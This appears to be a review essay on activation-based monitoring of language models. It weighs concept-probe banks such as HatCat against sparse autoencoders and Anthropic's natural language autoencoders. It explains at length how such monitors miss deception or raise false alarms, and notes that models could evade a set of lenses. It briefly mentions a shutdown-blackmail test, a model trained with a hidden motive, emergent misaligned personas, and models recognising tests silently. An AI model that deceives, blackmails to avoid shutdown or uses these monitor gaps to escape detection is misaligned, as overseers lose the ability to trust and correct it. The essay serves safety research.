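Some AI safety researchers want to monitor a model's activations as it runs and raise an alarm if they contain a worrying concept, such as deception, even when the model's text looks harmless. *Monitoring concepts*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 full-time researchers work on this and related uses of concept directions. A monitor built from probes needs a list of concepts to look for, and an existing ontology provides a long one. But where the ontology's categories differ from the model's concepts, the monitor may miss something or raise a false alarm.

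### HatCat's probes

HatCat, an open-source project started by Possum Hodgkin, uses an ontology for thousands of probes at once. Its concept list, *sumo-wordnet-v4*, combines SUMO with links to WordNet and arranges 7,269 concepts in five levels.

| Level | Concepts | HatCat's description |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | broad domains |
| 1 | 56 | top-level categories |
| 2 | 1,037 | abstract concepts |
| 3 | 2,069 | specific concepts |
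| 4 | 4,102 | concrete instances |

The five domains are minds and agents, created things, the physical world, living things, and information. The builders also added nine safety concepts by hand. Three concern personas, including one that masks true beliefs, three concern suppressed self-awareness, and three concern "techno-mysticism", such as messianic beliefs about the future of AI.

HatCat describes its pipeline in four steps:

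1. The model describes each concept in its own words, and HatCat trains a small classifier, which it calls a lens, to recognise the concept in the model's activations.
2. The lenses score the activations for each concept as the model generates text.
3. A separate set of lenses scores the text itself. If the two sets of scores differ a lot, HatCat reports deception.
4. HatCat can then strengthen or weaken a concept by changing the activations along the direction used to detect it.

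The website advertises about 8,000 concepts, a delay of less than 25 milliseconds and "94% suppression", but doesn't describe the experiments behind these figures. HatCat's *lens-gemma-3-4b-first-light-v1* documents 7,947 lenses trained on a related concept list. Each lens is a small neural network that learned from 50 positive and 50 negative examples and was tested on 20 of each. Neither source reports how accurate the lenses are.

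Tests this small can't show much about any one lens. If a lens detects 18 of 20 positive examples, its actual detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. If it makes no mistakes on 20 negative examples, its actual false-positive rate could still be as high as 14%. Judging by the file sizes, each lens has about 320,000 adjustable numbers, so it could easily fit 100 training examples without learning anything general.

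The third step also has a problem that better accuracy wouldn't fix. A model can have reasons unrelated to deception for representing something it hasn't written. In an example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Claude seems to plan the rhyme "rabbit" before reaching the end of a line. HatCat's method could count that as a disagreement between activations and text.

### Smaller banks with published results

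Two academic groups have published accuracy figures for concept probes. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) at the University of Toronto trained linear probes for only four concepts: ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They used sentences from old books as templates and had GPT-4o write two new passages for each, one with the concept and one without. In one pair for ambition, the first passage has someone aiming for a million followers, and the second has someone who needs the followers to see something. GPT-4o then labelled the passages again, and the researchers kept only pairs with opposite labels, which left between 8,296 and 15,350 examples per concept.

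Probes for ambition were 89–92% accurate in the middle and last layers of three models. In Llama 3 8B, a probe limited to 80 parameters still reached 80–88%, depending on the layer, so little of that accuracy can come from the probe's own capacity. The researchers also trained probes on random labels and tested them on the real ones. These probes scored about 50%, but any probe should, however much it can memorise, so this control is less informative. Hewitt and Liang's control avoids this problem by testing the probe on the random labels too.

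The average of Llama's input vectors, which contain no context, was enough to detect ambition with 87% accuracy, so most of the signal in short passages comes from word choice. Abdelwahab and colleagues want probes that work even when a model's words are misleading, but they labelled every example by its words. Their results therefore don't show whether the probes can detect a concept that the text conceals.

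Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, use a nonlinear method that needs as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept. At each layer, they train a predictor f that scores the activation h for the concept. They then compute the matrix

M = the average of ∇f(h)∇f(h)ᵀ over the training examples

The gradient ∇f(h) is the direction in which a small change to h raises the score fastest. The leading eigenvectors of M are therefore the directions that most affect the predictor's score. The method retrains the predictor with more weight on those directions, repeats this a few times, and then combines the directions from all layers into one detector.

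On one question-and-answer benchmark, detectors built on Llama 3.1 8B identified hallucinations (made-up content) with 93.8% accuracy, compared with 65.2% for GPT-4o when prompted to judge the text. The comparison favours the detectors because they had trained on examples from the same benchmark. On another benchmark, FAVA, the best detectors reached only 68.4%. Llama scored 54.3% there without correctly identifying a single hallucination. A later version of the work covers 512 concepts.

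The three projects balanced the number of concepts and the care taken over each one differently. The Toronto team labelled at least 360 examples per concept by hand to check GPT-4o's labels. Doing the same for HatCat's 7,269 concepts would take more than 2.6 million hand-made labels.

### Concepts missing from the list

A monitor can't report a concept that isn't on its list. HatCat's nine additions show that its builders knew SUMO and WordNet lacked some of what they wanted to detect. AlphaZero's chess concepts are a more extreme case, since no ontology lists them and even the researchers who found them struggled to describe them.

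A monitor may still miss a problem when the right word is on its list. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open models trained on examples of bad behaviour. The training strengthened features related to sarcasm, among others, and weakened features related to safety and the model's identity as an assistant. A large ontology would probably include sarcasm, but few people would have thought in advance to treat it as a warning sign. Even with the right probes, a monitor that raises an alarm only when a probe's score is high would miss the weakened features.

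Features learned without labels can help reveal what a list of concepts leaves out. *Dictionary Aligned Concept Control* (2026) starts from WordNet concepts, finds pictures and captions that illustrate them, and uses them to label the units of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for models that handle images and text. Units that don't fit any label well would be a good place to look for missing concepts. Researchers could run a similar check on HatCat by looking for SAE units that fire strongly when none of its lenses does. This should be possible because Google DeepMind (2025) released interpretability tools for all sizes of Gemma 3, including the one HatCat's lenses were trained on.

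An SAE can also miss categories that a person could easily add to a fixed list. The forum post *making linear probes interpretable*, which is about describing probes in terms of SAE units, reports trying to build a probe for American as opposed to Chinese cars and finding that the SAE had no suitable units.

### Categories spread over several features

A model may not have a single feature for a listed category. Suppose it represents lying, withholding information, flattery and bluffing by four perpendicular directions of length 1, w₁ to w₄, and the ontology calls all of them "deception". If a linear probe gives them equal weight, its direction, scaled to length 1, is

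v = (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄)/2

An activation that contains only bluffing then scores w₄·v = 1/2, compared with 1 on a probe for bluffing alone. If the random variation in scores is the same for both probes, bluffing is much harder to detect with the general probe. With k features instead of four, the general probe's score is 1/√k.

The probe could also do worse than this on some kinds of deception. If most of its training examples are outright lies, v will point mainly along w₁, and the probe may barely respond to withheld information. HatCat's nonlinear lenses could learn to recognise all four kinds, but only if the 50 positive examples included enough of each.

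Beaglehole and colleagues' work on hallucinations suggests that monitoring does miss things when its categories come from an ontology. They reused directions learned from questions and answers to detect hallucinations more generally. They report accuracy and F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is low if a detector misses many cases or raises many false alarms.

| Detector (Llama 3.1 8B) | Questions and answers: accuracy | F1 | General: accuracy | F1 |
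|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear directions from all layers | 93.7% | 0.938 | 84.6% | 0.721 |
| Ordinary probe on the best layer | 92.8% | 0.927 | 71.0% | 0.244 |

The two detectors perform almost equally well on the original task, but the ordinary probe nearly fails on the general one. Its 71.0% accuracy there is only slightly better than the 67.3% of a rival method that found almost no hallucinations. "Hallucination" may therefore cover several patterns that one direction from one layer doesn't capture, although the labeling could also differ between the two tasks. Testing the ordinary probe only on questions and answers would give no reason to expect this drop.

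### Parent probes that stay silent

Running a probe for every concept on a long list takes a lot of computation, which a monitor could reduce by using the ontology's hierarchy. For example, it could check "animal" first and run the probe for "dog" only if the "animal" probe fires. HatCat may do something like this. Its website describes every lens as reading the activations, but the documentation for its concept list mentions "hierarchical lens loading" without explaining the term. The full set of lenses takes up about 5.1 GB, while the website gives a memory requirement of less than 1 GB, so HatCat probably keeps only some of them loaded at once.

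In a five-level list, a concept at the bottom has four parents above it. As an illustration, suppose that each parent probe fires 95% of the time when it should, and that the misses are independent. The monitor then reaches the bottom concept with probability

0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

In the other 19% of cases, the monitor never runs the bottom probe, so that probe's accuracy makes no difference. If the bottom probe also works 95% of the time, the monitor detects the concept in about 77% of all cases.

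This matters even if the misses aren't independent. If no two of the four parents ever miss the same case, the monitor reaches the bottom concept 80% of the time. This rises to 95% only if all four always miss the same cases.

An example in HatCat's documentation loads the deception lens, a probe for that concept, from a folder called "layer4". If the number refers to a level in the concept hierarchy, deception has four levels of parents above it, one of which might be a general concept such as social interaction. A social interaction probe trained mostly on conversations between people might not activate while a model working alone falsifies a test log, and the monitor would then never run its deception probe.

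This example also shows why an average of 81% can be misleading. The parent probe may detect some concepts almost every time and others almost never, because its training examples included nothing like them. Feature absorption leaves similar gaps in SAEs, but the probe's gaps come from narrow training examples. Testing a parent probe separately on each child concept would reveal gaps that a single accuracy figure for the parent doesn't show.

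Lowering the parents' thresholds would help. If each parent fired 99% of the time when it should, the monitor would reach the bottom concept about 96% of the time. But the parents would also fire more often when they shouldn't, so the monitor would run more of the probes below them and save less computation.

### Readable categories that raise false alarms

If someone asks a model to summarise *Othello*, its activations will probably contain information about deception, because Iago deceives nearly everyone. A deception probe that fires here has correctly detected the topic, but the model isn't deceiving anybody. HatCat's lenses may be especially prone to such false alarms because they learn from a model's own descriptions of each concept, and a description of deception is usually honest.

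A monitor can raise an alarm because a category is decodable from the model, even when the model doesn't use that category. Researchers could check whether the model uses it by intervening on the model, but doing that for every alarm would be slow.

Even very accurate probes would produce a lot of false alarms on a list this long. As an illustration, suppose that each of the 7,269 probes has a false-positive rate of 0.1% per token. The average number of false alarms per token is

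7,269 × 0.001 ≈ 7

A 500-token answer would then produce an average of about 3,600 false alarms. That average is the same whether or not the probes err independently, although related probes would tend to fire together. Reducing it to one false alarm per answer would require each probe to have a false-positive rate of about one in 3.6 million tokens, which is far too low to verify with 20 negative examples.

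Users could watch only the nine safety concepts on the list, but at the same rate those would still raise four or five false alarms per answer. Requiring a probe to fire on several tokens in a row would remove many isolated mistakes. It would help less with *Othello*, where the topic stays the same for the whole answer.

The problem is worse for rare concepts, because most of a probe's alarms can be false even when it is 90% accurate. Abdelwahab and colleagues tested whether their probes could follow a concept through a longer text, using 32-sentence stories in which the concept appeared in only two sentences. Averaged over 50 stories, the ambition probe's output rose above 0.5 in those two sentences and fell below it elsewhere. Such an average can hide many errors in individual stories. A probe that was wrong about 10% of the sentences with the concept and 10% of those without it would raise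 an average of 1.8 correct alarms and three false ones per story.

### Relations between concepts

Some warnings depend on how concepts are related, which a list of scores for individual concepts can't express. "The customer is deceiving the bank" and "the bank is deceiving the customer" involve the same three concepts, so probes for customer, bank and deception might give the same scores for both, even though an investigator would need to know who is deceiving whom.

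In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude has an opportunity to blackmail an engineer who plans to shut it down. A method that translates activations into text gave this description of one response: "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." A manipulation probe might well give the same activation a high score. Someone who saw only that score could easily conclude that Claude was planning to manipulate the engineer, even though Claude is the target in the description.

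SUMO can distinguish who performs an action from who undergoes it. Its axiom about killing, for example, gives the agent and the patient separate roles. A bank of probes keeps SUMO's categories but drops the relations between them. The builders could add a concept such as "deception of the user by the model", but they would need a new entry for every combination they cared about. With ten kinds of participant and 20 harmful actions, each with an agent and a different victim, they would need 10 × 9 × 20 = 1,800 entries.

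Probes for relations are possible in principle. Cao and colleagues' probe takes activations for two words at once, and its score can depend on the order of the words. But a monitor would first have to identify which two words to compare, and the probe's results for the direction of a relation were weak.

### The case for a fixed list

A fixed list is still useful, mainly because people can inspect it before anything goes wrong. A regulator could ask why a list has no entry for sabotage, or check which examples a company used to define manipulation. Abdelwahab and colleagues object to SAEs because researchers can't decide in advance which concepts an SAE will learn, which is a problem when users need to trust the monitor.

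A fixed list also makes comparison easier. The Toronto team can use the same examples to train a probe for envy on any open model, so differences between models don't come from different definitions of envy. An SAE must be trained separately for each model, and two SAEs may not learn the same units. Even with a fixed list, though, a probe score of 0.7 may not mean the same thing on two models.

Another advantage of linear probes is that they need little compute. Each one does little more than one multiplication for each number in the activation, so running a few on every token adds almost nothing to the compute needed to run the model. Using a second language model to read all the text would take far more. Even HatCat's larger lenses are small compared with a language model.

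HatCat's concept list is meant to be one of many. In the *Fractal Transparency Web*, HatCat's plan for a wider monitoring system, different groups build their own lists and translate between them. The argument is that a model might learn to evade one set of lenses but would find it much harder to evade many. This depends on the sets having different weaknesses. Two groups that both start from WordNet and train their lenses on model-written examples would probably miss many of the same things. Also, if an alarm from any one set counts, each additional set adds false alarms.

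### Features found first and named later

Researchers can wait for a model to change and then look for the features responsible, instead of choosing concepts in advance. The best-known example is the study of emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, traces this to SAE units that represent "misaligned personas". The researchers compared the units' activity before and after training, tested the ones that had changed most, and named them based on the texts that activated them.

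One unit, which the researchers called a toxic persona, had an especially strong effect. Strengthening it made a model more misaligned, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. The researchers could also use it to tell misaligned models from aligned ones, sometimes before tests of the models' answers revealed a problem.

A list written in advance might well have missed this. Someone worried about a model trained on insecure code would naturally look for concepts such as software vulnerabilities. HatCat's list includes a general concept for roles and styles of self-presentation, but a probe for it might fire on any character, including a harmless one.

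Later work supports the main finding. Vetter and colleagues found that strengthening a single feature could make as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned. They could also bring misaligned models back to nearly their original rates of misalignment. When they searched a million web documents for text related to these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. So the features seem to come at least partly from characters in human writing, and a person could easily describe them once they knew where to look.

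According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the relevant part of the activation space exists before any misaligned training. If so, a probe could in principle have covered it from the start, but nobody knew the category was worth monitoring.

Naming a feature after finding it carries a different risk, because the name may overstate what the feature represents. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* notes that earlier work on activations had found persona and style entangled, so a "toxic persona" unit might respond partly to a sarcastic tone. Researchers also need something to compare, such as a model before and after training, and a model misaligned from the start would not provide that contrast.

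The two approaches work well together, because once researchers have found a feature and tested its effects, they can add a probe for it to a fixed list and run it with little compute. But the list will always lag behind the discoveries.

### Translating activations into text

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders do away with the list. Like an SAE, a natural language autoencoder compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed version is a passage of ordinary text:

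activation h → text → rebuilt activation ĥ

One copy of the language model writes a text description of h, and another uses only that description to produce ĥ, a reconstruction of h. Training rewards both copies for making ĥ close to h. Because the description is text, it can express relations, such as who is manipulating whom.

Anthropic used the method to look for signs that Claude recognised a test without saying so. Descriptions containing such signs appeared in 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions during coding, although Claude never wrote that it was being tested. They appeared on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations from users who had agreed to share their data. The low rate in ordinary conversations suggests that the method doesn't produce these descriptions indiscriminately, but it isn't a direct measure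 of false alarms, because benchmark problems and ordinary conversations differ in many other ways.

In another experiment, an AI auditor had to discover the hidden motive of a Claude model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to misbehave. Without access to the training data responsible, the auditor succeeded only 12–15% of the time with the new method, compared with less than 3% with other interpretability tools.

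The descriptions can also be wrong. One included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" as a quotation from the text, which didn't contain it. Checking the text easily catches errors like that, but there is no similar way to check a false claim about the model's reasoning. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being understandable or faithful. In principle, the two copies of the model could develop a private code in which odd word choices carry information. In tests, the descriptions did become more informative as training went on.

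Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, points out that the training began with examples written by another Claude model, which had been asked to imagine what a model's thoughts would sound like. The descriptions sound like an inner monologue partly because of those examples, so a phrase such as "this feels like" is poor evidence that the model feels anything.

When Anthropic published the method in May 2026, the main practical obstacle was the amount of computation it required. The system writes hundreds of tokens for each activation it describes. At 300 tokens per description, describing one activation for every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take three million tokens. Anthropic called the method impractical for large-scale monitoring during training.

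Methods that need less compute return single words. The Jacobian lens, also from Anthropic, estimates how an activation in the middle of a model tends to affect later output, and lists the vocabulary tokens the activation points towards. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts activations into clusters, largely ignores the clusters that give poor results, and filters out irrelevant tokens. In their tests, it was more reliable at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. It needs only one linear map per layer, but it still lists separate words without showing how they are related.

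By December 2026, monitoring activations had become a priority at Anthropic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team has moved from trying to account for a model's mechanisms completely to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so its written reasoning may reveal less. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations.

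Free-text descriptions don't depend on a fixed list, but they still use human words. They can combine those words in new ways, so they can cover far more than 7,269 labels. If a model had a concept that took pages to explain, a short description would still leave much of it out. Hewitt and colleagues propose coining new words for machine concepts to handle such cases. The difference between h and ĥ roughly indicates how much a description has missed, although part of it may arise only because the second copy of the model is poor at turning text back into activations.
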